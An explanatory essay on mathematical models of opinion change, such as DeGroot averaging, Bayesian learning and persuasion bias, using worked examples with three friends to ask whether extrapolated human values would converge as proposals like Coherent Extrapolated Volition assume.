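# When deliberation converges: formal models of opinion change and what they imply for extrapolating values

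## What do models of opinion change describe, and what do they have to do with values?

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change when they exchange them, and how the views of a whole group end up after many exchanges. Psychologists and mathematicians built the first formal models in the 1950s and 1960s. Statisticians and economists added models of rational learning. Physicists joined in from the 1970s, because a population whose members influence their neighbours is a little like a magnet, in which many local interactions produce one large pattern. The subject was at first a fringe interest among physicists but is now an active field, which *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews at length.

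Much of this work goes back to 1997, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked why people's differences do not all eventually disappear if people grow more alike when they interact. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) recounts that a broad class of the earliest models ends in complete agreement unless the group is split into subgroups that have no contact with each other. Real groups often keep their disagreements for decades, and later modellers have mostly been trying to identify what the early models lacked.

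The same mathematics is relevant to a hope many people have about ethics, that moral disagreement would shrink if everyone knew more and had longer to think. A formal model can show what would have to be true of the thinking, and of the people doing it, for disagreement to shrink in this way, but it cannot settle whether the hope is justified.

### The parts of a model

Suppose three friends, Anna, Ben and Chloe, argue about how much of their income well-off people ought to give away. Anna thinks 2%, Ben thinks 10%, and Chloe thinks 30%. In a model of this conversation, each friend is an agent, which means someone who holds an opinion, and the opinions are the three percentages. The model also needs an update rule, which calculates each agent's next opinion from the current opinions and any evidence that has come in.

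Under one simple update rule, each friend moves halfway from their own figure to the group average in every round. The average is 14%. After one round the friends are at 8%, 12% and 22%, and after two rounds they are at 11%, 13% and 18%. Each figure's distance from the average halves every round, so all three approach 14%. A state that the update rule leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. Under this rule, any figure that all three friends share is a fixed point, so they would also stay at 3% or 40% if they all held that figure.

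Opinions need not be plain numbers. If the friends wonder whether a certain charity really saves lives, each can hold a probability, and the obvious update rule is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Or each friend can hold a list of judgments: that distance makes no difference to a duty, that parents may put their own children first, that nobody has to give until it hurts. These judgments can clash with each other, so Anna may have reason to change one even without hearing from anyone else. Starnini and colleagues catalogue the formats in use, from yes-or-no answers and the 0-to-10 scales of social surveys to lists with one entry for each issue. The format can matter a good deal, because a yes-or-no question has no halfway point, and an agent who yields to others has to adopt a neighbour's answer, or the majority's, outright.

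Update rules differ even more than formats do. In most of the models, agents can move towards the opinions they hear, which the literature calls assimilation. In some, agents can move away from an opinion that is too far from their own (distancing). In others, agents move up when they hear an opinion above some neutral point and down when they hear one below it (directional updating). Suppose the friends regard 15% as neutral. When Ben, at 10%, hears Chloe's 30%, assimilation and directional updating both push him up, and distancing pushes him down. When a fourth guest suggests 12%, assimilation still pushes Ben up, but directional updating now pushes him down, because 12% is below neutral. So a researcher who sees Ben shift only once cannot tell which rule he follows. Starnini and colleagues point out that experiments in general face this difficulty.

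Models of opinion change can cover values partly because researchers use the word "opinion" loosely. Flache and colleagues use it for anything that social influence changes. In their driving example, an opinion may be a stance on how fast people should drive on a highway, a belief about how fast they do drive, or the speed at which the agent drives. Starnini and colleagues likewise note that researchers often formalise individual values and social norms in much the same way as opinions. The same equations apply in each case, but a roadside camera could supply the correct figure for average speed, while there may be no correct figure for how fast people should drive. A theorem that relies only on averaging therefore applies to values as well as beliefs, but a theorem about learning from evidence applies to values only if questions about values have correct answers for the evidence to indicate.

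### Four things that "converge" can mean

In this literature, and still more in philosophical writing that borrows from it, "converge" covers four different results.

In the weakest sense, opinions converge if they stop changing or approach a limit. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, show that even this can fail with two agents who each adopt the other's view at every step. If they start with different views, they swap them forever. Opinions can also stop changing without agreeing. If all three friends refuse to change their minds, their opinions have converged in this sense from the start, at 2, 10 and 30.

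Agents reach consensus when their opinions all converge to the same limit. The halfway rule produces consensus, but the percentage the friends agree on depends on where they began. If Chloe had started at 60% instead of 30%, they would have ended at 24% instead of 14%. An outcome is start-independent if it is the same whatever opinions the agents began with. For example, if the friends ignored each other and each moved halfway towards the traditional tithe of 10% every week, they would end at 10% from any starting point. The same rule would work just as well with 1% or 50% in place of the tithe, so ending at 10% doesn't show that 10% is the right answer. Convergence, consensus and start-independence together don't guarantee the fourth result, truth.

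The four do not quite form a sequence in which each requires the one before. If each friend drifts back to the figure they grew up with, the outcome does not depend on the opinions they voiced at dinner, but the friends never agree. A group can also reach the truth even when its final belief depends heavily on its first beliefs. Golub and Jackson study societies in which every agent's first belief is the true value plus an independent error. Repeated averaging then yields a weighted average of the first beliefs, and in a large society the errors cancel, provided that no single agent keeps a lasting share of the influence. But if everyone's first belief were five points higher, the consensus would be five points too high. If everybody listens to just one person, they still agree completely, but they are as wrong as that person was at the start.

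Models of opinion leave out motivation, which philosophical treatments sometimes require in addition to agreement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people would come to aim at a good future, sets the standard as widespread, accurate and motivational agreement, meaning that most people with power hold the correct view and are moved to act on it. The three friends would fall short of this standard if they all came to believe, correctly, that they ought to give away 14% of their income but gave nothing.

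### Acting on what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a very powerful AI should start by acting on what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they want to be and had grown up farther together, "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". In his simplest illustration, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so there is a good sense in which Fred wants box B. Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, has the AI act on such wishes to whatever extent most existing people, extrapolated this way, would predictably want the same things.

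Value extrapolation proposals aim to work out what people would value if they knew more and reflected longer, and to act on the result. All four meanings of "converge" appear in Yudkowsky's essay, but his proposal depends on some much more than others. It needs extrapolated wishes to settle enough to be predictable, and it needs many people's wishes to agree. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one of 60%. The procedure also must not manufacture agreement, and Yudkowsky holds that the AI should not force an answer if humanity turns out to want nothing coherent.

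He is less worried about the result depending on the starting point. Different initial definitions of what it means to extrapolate a wish might lead to different stable end states, or all to much the same one, and he accepts several end states if each would be good to live in. He thinks it quite unlikely that there is a single unifying moral theory to discover, but the procedure should arrive at one if it exists and is compelling enough.

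Yudkowsky's main reasons for expecting people's wishes to agree are that many disagreements rest on mistakes of fact or poor thinking, which better-informed and quicker minds would correct, and that some of the impulses behind the rest would matter less in the people we wish we were. Forethought expects something closer to the opposite. It compares people reflecting on their values to two walkers who set out from the same spot, each in any direction. After ten metres they must still be near each other, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. On this view, people today agree as much as they do partly because they have done so little moral reflection.

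The disagreement is about the update rule. Under the halfway rule, the differences between the friends halve in every round. If each friend instead takes an independent random step in every round, the expected squared distance between any two of them grows by the same amount each time. So from the same three opening figures, more reflection brings the friends together under the first rule and tends to drive them apart under the second. Actual reflection is presumably a mixture of averaging and wandering, and Forethought describes it only as at least partly random. Nobody can determine from the mathematics how much of each it contains.

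### Who are the agents?

Using any of these models to extrapolate values requires deciding what the agents represent. They can be interpreted in at least three ways, and an argument that supports one interpretation may not support another.

In most of the literature, the agents are different people who talk to each other. The update rule is then a claim about human psychology, and the evidence for it is still thin. Flache and colleagues conclude that the models cannot yet reliably explain or predict particular real cases, and warn that a rule that fits one setting may fail in another, for instance because influence is stronger face to face than through a computer. Value extrapolation does involve people in conversation. Yudkowsky's formula has people growing up together because he does not want to know what a person would conclude alone in a padded cell. But the conversation he has in mind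 is hypothetical, between better-informed people, and much longer than any experiment. Someone who applies a rule that psychologists measured on students over an afternoon needs to argue that it would still hold in such a conversation.

The agents can also be successive stages of one person's reflection: Anna now, Anna after a year of reading, and Anna after fifty years. Influence then runs only forwards, since the younger Anna cannot hear from the older one. Without the mutual influence that brought the three friends' views together, what matters is whether the sequence reaches a fixed point, where Anna thinks it all over once more and keeps the same view. Yudkowsky describes a similar process, in which a person asks which definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more, lets that wiser self choose the next definition, and continues until the answer stops changing. He says that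 such a process can settle, not that it will. Most of the models assume that one update rule governs every stage. That assumption needs defending here, because people who reflect also change their minds about how to reflect.

Finally, the agents can be several simulated runs of the same person's reflection. In Yudkowsky's essay, Fred would need years of education before he could say how an AI should work, and different "Everett branches" of Fred (parallel histories, on one interpretation of quantum mechanics) would probably design different AIs. Forethought expects that advanced AI will let each person run billions of such reflections, from different starting points and by different methods. If runs that never communicate all end in the same place, that is direct evidence of start-independence, at least across the starts and methods tried. If the runs compare notes and average their views,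 they will tend to agree anyway, so their agreement is no longer evidence of start-independence. Anyone using this reading has to show that the simulations are faithful to the person and that the person has reason to go along with the result. Forethought doubts that many people would go along with it, since some would see their idealised self as an alien creature.

### The families of models

The table lists the main families of models. In some, agents share their opinions; in others, they see each other's choices, or exchange nothing and all see the same evidence. The models also differ in how well agents understand where other people's opinions came from, which can determine the outcome. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) finds that Bayesian agents end up agreeing on the best action under fairly generous conditions, while naive agents, who don't notice when several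 people are repeating the same information, may not end up agreeing.

| Family | What agents exchange | What drives change | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated averaging | Current opinions | Each agent takes a weighted average of the opinions it hears | Consensus in a connected group, at a point that depends on the start |
| Averaging with attachment to first opinions | Current opinions | Averaging, plus a steady pull back to where the agent began | Opinions settle closer together but still apart |
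| Averaging among the like-minded | Opinions that are close enough to count | Averaging within a limit on how far apart agents may be | Consensus if the limit is wide, separate camps if it is narrow |
| Averaging with distancing | Current opinions | Attraction to nearby views, repulsion from remote ones | Often two opposed poles |
| Averaging with a pull towards the truth | Current opinions | Averaging, while some agents also respond to a fixed true value | Agreement at or near the truth, if those agents reach the rest |
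| Bayesian learning from shared evidence | Nothing; all see the same evidence | Bayes' rule | Forecasts grow together, if nobody rules out what others think possible |
| Bayesian exchange of opinions | Probabilities | Each agent infers the evidence behind the other's opinion | Agreement, if the agents began with the same probabilities |
| Learning from earlier choices | Visible choices | Each agent weighs private evidence against what others did | Often agreement on an action, sometimes the wrong one |
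| Reflective equilibrium | Nothing between people | One person adjusts judgments and principles until they fit together | A coherent view, possibly one of several |

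## When does repeated averaging end in agreement?

The social psychologist John French published the first model of repeated averaging in 1956. He wanted to measure social power, meaning a person's ability to change the group's final opinion. In his model, each agent's next opinion is the plain average of its own opinion and the others it can see. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) reports that French listed several conditions for consensus without proving them, and that the mathematician Frank Harary corrected and proved them in work published in 1959.

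In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot let agents weight each other's opinions unequally. His agents were experts who assigned different probabilities to the same events and needed to agree on one set of probabilities. Earlier statisticians had defined that set as the equilibrium of a betting game modelled on horse racing, which takes some work to solve. Under DeGroot's procedure, each expert only has to hear from the people they trust, not from the whole group.

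### The rule and an example

Each agent divides one unit of trust among the members of the group, including itself, and these shares are its trust weights. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with an average of the group's opinions, using the same trust weights every time. If T is the table of trust weights, with one row per agent, and x(t) is the list of opinions after t rounds, then x(t+1) = T x(t).

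Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe discuss the claim that distance makes no difference to a duty to help. On a scale from 0 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete acceptance), Anna starts at 0, Ben at 0.6 and Chloe at 1. Anna and Chloe each give half their trust to themselves and half to Ben. Ben gives half to himself and a quarter to each of the others. The rows of T are therefore (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (0, 1/2, 1/2).

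| Round | Anna | Ben | Chloe | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.55 | 0.675 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.4875 | 0.55 | 0.6125 | 0.125 |

All three approach 0.55. Anna and Chloe end up agreeing although neither ever listens to the other, because both of them affect Ben.

The consensus of 0.55 is an average of the three starting opinions, weighted by each friend's influence. The friends reach the same consensus whether we start from their opinions at round 0 or at round 1. For this to hold for every set of starting opinions, each person's influence must equal the sum of the trust they receive, including from themselves, with each person's trust multiplied by that person's own influence. Anna receives half of her own trust and a quarter of Ben's, so her influence equals half of itself plus a quarter of Ben's, which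 makes it half of Ben's. The same is true of Chloe. Since the three weights add up to 1, they must be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the consensus is 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.55. The influence weights are a left eigenvector of T with eigenvalue 1. Golub and Jackson point out that Google's PageRank scores web pages in a similar way, with links in place of trust.

*Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) explains the same result with a random walk. A token starts with Anna and moves once per round, with probabilities equal to the current holder's trust weights. Anna's opinion after t rounds is the average of everyone's starting opinions, weighted by each person's chance of holding the token at that point. The friends come to agree because, after enough moves, those chances no longer depend on who had the token first. A person's influence weight is the share of time the token spends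 with them in the long run.

An agent can gain influence by listening less. If Anna kept 90% of her trust for herself and gave Ben only 10%, her influence would rise from 1/4 to 5/8, even though Ben and Chloe would trust her no more than before. The consensus would drop from 0.55 to 0.275.

The gap in the table halves every round because Anna and Chloe each move to the midpoint between themselves and Ben. In general, how fast opinions converge depends on the eigenvalues of T. Some patterns of opinion keep their shape under averaging and only shrink. The pattern (1, 0, −1), with Anna and Chloe equally far from Ben on opposite sides, shrinks by half each round, so its eigenvalue is 1/2. The pattern (1, −1, 1) disappears after one round, so its eigenvalue is 0. The friends' starting opinions are 0.55 × (1, 1, 1) − 0.5 × (1, 0, −1) − 0.05 × (1, −1, 1). Averaging leaves the first part unchanged,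 halves the second each round, and removes the third in the first round.

For larger groups, Golub and Jackson give the time to consensus as roughly proportional to −1/log|λ₂|, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value. |λ₂| is close to 1 when the group consists of subgroups whose members mostly trust each other. If two camps each agree internally and their members give 1% of their trust to the other camp, the gap between the camps shrinks by 2% per round and takes about 34 rounds to halve. An observer who watched for five rounds might well conclude that the camps would never agree.

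### Which groups agree?

If chains of trust link everyone in a group to everyone else, the group reaches consensus unless the lengths of all its loops of trust share a common divisor greater than 1. In that case the network is periodic, and opinions keep cycling from almost any starting point. The two agents who swap views forever are an example, because every loop in their network has an even number of steps. If even one member of a group gives some trust to their own current opinion, there is a loop of length 1, so the group will agree.

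Golub and Jackson illustrate how small a change can prevent consensus. Suppose Anna averages Ben's and Chloe's opinions, Ben adopts Anna's, and Chloe adopts Ben's. None of them gives their own opinion any weight, but there is one loop with two steps and another with three, so they reach consensus, with influence weights of 2/5 for Anna, 2/5 for Ben and 1/5 for Chloe. If Chloe adopts Anna's opinion instead of Ben's, all the loops have two steps. If Anna, Ben and Chloe then start at 0, 0.6 and 1, Anna moves to 0.8 and the other two move to 0, and the two sides swap opinions every round after that.

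Whether a group agrees depends on who listens to whom. The sizes of the trust weights affect only which opinion it settles on and how fast, as Proskurnikov and Tempo note. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (Noorazar, 2020) cites Berger's result that any group reaches consensus exactly when some power of T has a column with no zeros. Such a column means that one person, say Ben, has an opinion that reaches everybody in the same number of rounds.

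This condition also gives a short proof of consensus. Suppose that after every k rounds, each person's opinion contains at least a positive share ε of Ben's opinion at the start of those rounds. Any two people's opinions then differ by at most (1 − ε) times the largest gap at the start, so the gap shrinks to zero as the rounds repeat. In the example, everyone gives Ben exactly half their trust, so ε is 1/2 with k = 1, which matches the halving in the table.

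When some people cannot reach others through any chain of trust, the outcome depends on the closed groups. A group is closed if its members give no trust to anyone outside it. Two closed groups with no members in common cannot affect each other, and they generally settle at different points. Anyone who belongs to neither ends up between them. If one closed pair settles at 0.2 and another at 0.8, and Eve gives 30% of her trust to the first pair, 10% to the second and 60% to herself, she ends at 0.35. Her own first opinion has no effect on the result, even though she trusts herself more than anyone else. The whole population reaches consensus only if exactly one closed group contains no smaller closed group, and that group is not periodic.

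A person who listens to nobody is a closed group of one. Suppose Anna's row becomes (1, 0, 0) while Ben's and Chloe's rows stay the same. Anna stays at 0. Ben goes to 0.55 and then 0.475, Chloe goes to 0.8 and then 0.675, and both keep falling towards 0. Anna now has all the influence, although Ben still gives her only a quarter of his trust and Chloe gives her none. Everyone now takes 29 rounds to come within 0.01 of the consensus, compared with six in the original example.

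If Chloe refuses to listen as well, there are two closed groups, and Ben ends up at 0.5, between two people who never move. All three opinions converge, but there is no consensus. (People who keep only some attachment to their first opinions need a different model, which comes later.)

### Averaging never leaves the starting range

A weighted average always falls within the range of the numbers that go into it, so the highest opinion in the group never rises and the lowest never falls. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) extends this to trust weights that change from round to round. The opinions of friends who learn to trust each other more, or who fall out, still stay within the range they started in.

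The restriction is tighter when opinions are lists of judgments. Averaging keeps opinions within the convex hull of the starting opinions, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If Anna rejects two principles, at (0, 0), and Chloe accepts both, at (1, 1), they can agree only at a point on the line segment between them, such as (0.5, 0.5). They cannot come to accept the first principle and reject the second, at (1, 0), even if that is the best-supported position.

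I think the property that matters most for values is that averaging never moves anyone outside the range of initial opinions. If everyone in a society rates the acceptability of slavery between 0.7 and 1, no amount of averaging takes anyone below 0.7.

Yudkowsky's proposal depends on what people would wish for if they knew more, but averaging adds no knowledge. The model needs outside input, such as a new fact, argument or experience, to move opinions beyond their present range.

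Agents need not use weighted means for their opinions to stay within the starting range. *Robust Opinion Aggregation and its Dynamics* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Corrao and Lanzani, 2019) studies every update rule that meets three conditions. If everyone agrees, nobody changes their opinion. If some opinions rise and none falls, nobody's next opinion falls. If all opinions rise by the same amount, all the next opinions rise by that amount too. The median satisfies these conditions, as do some rules that discount extreme views. The first two conditions are enough to keep opinions within the starting range. If everyone held the group's highest opinion, they would all keep it, and lowering some of those opinions cannot raise anyone's next opinion above it.

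Consensus is less secure under these wider rules. If three people start at 0 and three at 1, and each takes the median of their own trio's opinions and those of two members of the other trio, nobody ever changes their opinion, because three of the five opinions come from their own trio. If they took weighted means of the same opinions instead, they would reach consensus. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues warn against inferring consensus from who listens to whom, because under many of their rules a speaker's weight depends on what the speaker says.

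### When is the consensus accurate?

Golub and Jackson prove that if individual errors are independent and each is zero on average, the consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero.

If opinions lie between 0 and 1, the variance of each error is at most 1. The variance of the consensus is then at most the sum of the squared influence weights, which cannot exceed the largest weight. So if the largest weight goes to zero, the typical error does too. Conversely, if one agent keeps a fixed share of the influence however many others join, a fixed share of that agent's error stays in the consensus.

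It can be hard to tell from the trust weights who will keep such a share. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, a leader listens to many followers, and each follower listens only to themselves and the leader. If each follower gives the leader 1% of their trust, and the leader gives 1% to all the followers together, the leader has half the influence, however many followers there are. In another example, people stand in a line and give most of their trust to the person in front. If that share is 90%, and the rest goes to the person behind, the first person in a long line has about 8/9 of the influence, although only one other person listens to them directly. To guarantee accuracy, Golub and Jackson require, roughly, that no small group gets vastly more trust than it gives, and that groups above a certain size give some trust to the bulk of society.

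Uneven influence can also make small groups less accurate. Suppose the three friends face a yes-or-no question of fact, each has an independent 60% chance of starting with the right answer, and they round their consensus to the nearer answer, tossing a coin if it is exactly in the middle. With equal influence, they are right 64.8% of the time. With the weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, they are right 62.4% of the time, and if Anna listens to nobody, 60%, the same as Anna alone. Mossel and Tamuz prove that equal influence is best for a group of any given size when everyone's first answer is equally reliable.

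The accuracy result also depends on its other assumptions. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) finds that if some agents start with no opinion, a network that would pool everyone's information in the standard model may instead settle on a view that reflects only a fraction of it. This problem seems likely to arise in extrapolating values, because many people have never thought about the moral questions that an extrapolation would need to settle. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that any accurate averaging rule has inaccurate rules arbitrarily close to it within their wider class.

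Quick agreement isn't a sign of accuracy either. If everyone in a large group trusts everyone equally, including themselves, the group agrees in one round and is about right. A group that copies one person agrees just as fast, however wrong that person is. A group whose members keep nearly all their trust for themselves and spread the rest evenly may take many rounds to agree, but its final answer will be about right.

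### Does respect for others commit people to averaging?

DeGroot offered averaging as a convenient procedure. The philosopher Keith Lehrer, whose 1976 model is identical to DeGroot's according to Noorazar, thought that rationality required it. Lehrer and Wagner developed the idea in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981) and applied it to ethics and politics as well as science.

Their argument starts from people's respect for each other as judges of the question. If Anna thinks Ben is any good at judging it, she should give his opinion some weight. Refusing to average, they say, is the same as giving everyone else a weight of zero, which treats them as worthless on the subject. Anna doesn't believe that, so to be consistent she has to average. If the friends still disagree after one round, they should average again because they still respect each other, and repeated averaging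 brings them to consensus. Lehrer concluded that people who respect each other and understand what that respect implies cannot go on disagreeing.

If this were right, mutual respect would produce moral agreement without any new evidence, which would be very good news for value extrapolation. The argument has some force, because it is uncomfortable to say "I'm sure of this, and someone I trust on such matters is sure of the opposite". But Anna can also relieve the discomfort by trusting Ben less, or by asking him for his reasons and judging those. Refusing to average amounts to giving the other person zero weight only if one has already agreed to settle the matter by averaging. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, for example, defends keeping one's view when a peer disagrees, unless one has independent evidence of being the one who is wrong.

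Loewer and Laddaga similarly objected that respect for other people's views does not show that linear averaging is the correct way to take them into account. Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe give a factual claim probabilities of 0.01, 0.6 and 0.9. With the trust weights of the earlier example, linear averaging takes them to about 0.53. If they instead take weighted geometric means of the probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1, they end at about 0.40. Gilardoni and Clayton show in *On Reaching a Consensus* that this logarithmic method leads to consensus under essentially the same conditions as the linear one. So with the same respect for each other, the friends can agree on a probability above or below one half, depending on which method they use.

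Wagner answered this objection with a theorem. When there are at least three possible answers, weighted averaging is the only method that satisfies two conditions: if every member gives an answer zero probability, so does the group, and the group's probability for an answer depends only on the members' probabilities for that answer. The first condition is hard to dispute. The second is more debatable, and the logarithmic method violates it because of the rescaling. Even for someone who accepts both conditions, the theorem only shows how to combine a set of opinions once and gives no reason to repeat the procedure.

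I think the repetition is the weakest step, and the critics press it hardest.

After one round, Anna has already taken Ben's opinion into account, and his moving a little towards her and Chloe tells her nothing new about the question. If she averages again, she counts some of the same information twice. Repeated averaging also gives stubborn people more influence, as when Anna raised hers from 1/4 to 5/8 just by listening less. And it makes the amount of respect almost irrelevant. Two camps that give each other 1% of their trust, or a thousandth of that, will agree completely if they keep averaging for long enough. It is hard to believe that such slight respect commits anyone to complete agreement.

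Lehrer and Wagner had another interpretation, in which each round stands for a different kind of expertise. The first set of weights measures how well people judge the question, the second how well they judge who is good at judging it, and so on. This avoids the double counting, but hardly anyone has views about their friends' skill at even the fifth level. Proving that the group reaches agreement also requires a stronger theorem, because the weights can differ at every level.

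The argument may be stronger when there is no fact to get right. If three friends are choosing a restaurant, their weights can express how much they care about each other's wishes, and nobody has to show that averaging makes the choice more accurate. Repeating the procedure also makes more sense, because a friend who hardly changes position may have a strong preference, and the others may be glad to give way to it.

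This defence works because the friends want to agree, and it is much less convincing for deep moral disagreements, where people often don't. Someone who gives way on a restaurant has usually not changed their mind about the food. The weights also don't distinguish a strong preference from indifference to what others want, since both show up as a refusal to compromise. That may not matter much for a dinner, but it matters a great deal if the result is supposed to guide action on behalf of everyone, because the person who cares least about the others would have the most say.

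## Why can disagreement on many issues shrink to one dimension?

People may repeatedly average their opinions with other people's, even though this counts some information twice. If they do, their disagreements on different subjects should gradually follow the same pattern, with the same people at opposite ends on both foreign aid and school uniforms.

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, model people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. They call this failure persuasion bias, and Corazzini and co-authors later tested it in the laboratory. In the model, the bias makes a person's influence on the group depend on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. It also makes opinions on many issues converge to a single "left-right" spectrum.

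### When averaging stops being good statistics

Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe each estimate how many lives a charity saves. Their errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, and nobody has any other information. Ben hears from Anna and Chloe, who each hear only from Ben.

In the first round, averaging follows from Bayes' rule. With errors of this kind, the best estimate weights each figure by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. The three figures are equally precise, so Anna and Chloe should each give half their trust to their own figure and half to Ben's, and Ben should give a third to each of the three.

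After that round, Ben's opinion contains all three estimates in equal shares, and nobody can improve on it with the information the group has. Ben should now stop averaging, and Anna and Chloe should adopt his opinion. If they all reuse their old weights instead, Ben's own estimate makes up 8/18 of his next opinion and the other two make up 5/18 each, because part of what Anna and Chloe tell him is his own estimate coming back. In the end, Ben's influence weight is 3/7 and the others' are 2/7 each, only because more people listen to him.

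The damage is slight in a group of three, where the variance of the final error is about 4% higher than necessary. But suppose Ben has 30 friends who each listen only to themselves and to him, and everyone again weights all the opinions they hear equally. Ben ends up with 34% of the influence, although his estimate should get about 3%. The variance of the consensus is four times that of Ben's opinion after one round, so the group would have done much better to settle on that opinion.

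People could avoid the mistake by keeping track of who has heard what. Anna can recover Chloe's estimate by tripling Ben's new opinion and subtracting Ben's first estimate and her own. With 30 people and several rounds, hardly anyone would manage it.

Identifying independent sources may be even harder with values. Someone who hears the same figure from ten people can ask where they got it, and may find that they all read one report. Ten people who share a moral conviction may also owe it to one persuasive teacher, but they often won't remember that, and may not think it matters. A shared source matters only if a moral opinion is evidence of something, such as a moral truth or what people would think after reflection. Anyone who treats moral opinions as evidence needs to know how many independent sources there are.

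### The pattern that lasts longest

Averaging also works when each person holds a list of opinions. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, allows an opinion to be a probability distribution over future climates, or a list of numbers describing how someone pronounces a word. If each person uses the same trust weights for every issue, the same averaging rule applies to each issue separately.

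In the earlier example, the friends' opinions split into patterns that keep their shape under averaging and shrink at different rates. With three people, the starting opinions on any issue are

c(1, 1, 1) + a·v₂ + b·v₃,

where c is the eventual consensus and v₂ and v₃ are two patterns of disagreement. If these patterns shrink by factors of λ₂ and λ₃ per round, the opinions after t rounds are

c(1, 1, 1) + a·λ₂ᵗ·v₂ + b·λ₃ᵗ·v₃.

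Suppose v₂ is the pattern that shrinks more slowly. Dividing the disagreement by λ₂ᵗ leaves a·v₂ + b(λ₃/λ₂)ᵗ·v₃, and the second term goes to zero as t grows. The remaining disagreement is therefore almost exactly a multiple of v₂, with a size that depends on a. The same argument works for larger groups, because every other pattern fades relative to the slowest one.

The trust weights alone determine v₂, so it is the same for every issue. Only the consensus c and the coefficient a vary by issue. After enough rounds, each person's entry in v₂ determines where they stand relative to the others on every issue. People line up in the same order each time, or in reverse order where a has the opposite sign. This ordering is effectively a left-right spectrum, although nobody has connected one issue with another.

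### Two unrelated issues line up

Suppose the three friends use the weights (3/4, 1/4, 0) for Anna, (1/8, 3/4, 1/8) for Ben and (0, 1/4, 3/4) for Chloe. Compared with the example in the previous section, everyone moves half as far in each round, and the influence weights are still 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The pattern (1, 0, −1) now keeps 3/4 of its size each round, and (1, −1, 1), with Ben on one side and Anna and Chloe on the other, keeps 1/2. So the size of the second pattern relative to the first shrinks to 2/3 of its previous value each round.

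The friends discuss whether their country should give more foreign aid and whether schools should require uniforms. On a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), they start at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 on aid and at 0.6, 0.2 and 1 on uniforms. These split into

- aid: 0.55(1, 1, 1) − 0.1(1, 0, −1) − 0.25(1, −1, 1)
- uniforms: 0.5(1, 1, 1) − 0.2(1, 0, −1) + 0.3(1, −1, 1)

| Round | Aid: Anna | Aid: Ben | Aid: Chloe | Uniforms: Anna | Uniforms: Ben | Uniforms: Chloe |
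|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.431 | 0.613 | 0.544 | 0.463 | 0.425 | 0.688 |
| 4 | 0.503 | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0.455 | 0.481 | 0.582 |
| 8 | 0.539 | 0.551 | 0.559 | 0.481 | 0.499 | 0.521 |

Ben starts as the keenest on aid and the most opposed to uniforms. By round 8 he is in the middle on both, with Anna below him and Chloe above. The correlation between the three friends' positions on the two issues rises from −0.65 to 0.98.

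No underlying outlook explains why support for aid goes with support for uniforms among the friends at round 8. If Anna and Chloe had swapped their starting opinions on aid, support for aid would have gone with opposition to uniforms by then. Similarly, if people's remaining moral disagreements line up after long discussion, that is weak evidence that they hold two deeply different moral outlooks.

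### When the result fails

The friends' disagreements have nearly disappeared by the time they line up. At round 8, Anna and Chloe are 0.02 apart on aid and 0.04 apart on uniforms. Both gaps would be less than half a point on a survey scale from 0 to 10. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) points out that under repeated averaging, any measure of polarization based on variance goes to zero, but measures that ignore the overall size of the differences need not. Correlation also ignores size, so two researchers studying this group could report opposite trends if one used variance and the other used correlation.

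Larger differences can line up along one dimension if a group consists of separate camps. The two camps in the previous section give each other 1% of their trust. If differences within each camp halve every round, less than 1% of them remain after seven rounds, but the gap between the camps is still 87% of what it was. The remaining disagreement then depends mostly on which camp people belong to. This looks more like party politics, but the camps have to start far apart for the disagreement to stay large. If 200 people with random opinions are split into two camps of 100, the camps' averages typically differ by only about a seventh of the spread among individuals.

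The result also assumes that how much one person trusts another is the same on every subject. If the friends heard each other's views on aid through Ben but on uniforms through Anna, Ben would end up in the middle on aid and Anna in the middle on uniforms. Each issue would still have a longest-lasting pattern of disagreement, but the patterns would differ. People who weight opinions by reliability would presumably trust different people on different subjects, because few people are equally reliable about everything. Someone who trusts fellow party members on every subject comes closer to meeting the assumption.

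Even with the same weights throughout, the order of opinions may never settle. Suppose Anna splits her trust equally between herself and Ben, Ben between himself and Chloe, and Chloe between herself and Anna. If their opinions start at 0, 0.6 and 1, they take turns having the highest, and the original order returns only after six rounds. Two patterns of disagreement shrink equally fast here, so neither outlasts the other. On another issue, the friends may be at a different point in the cycle.

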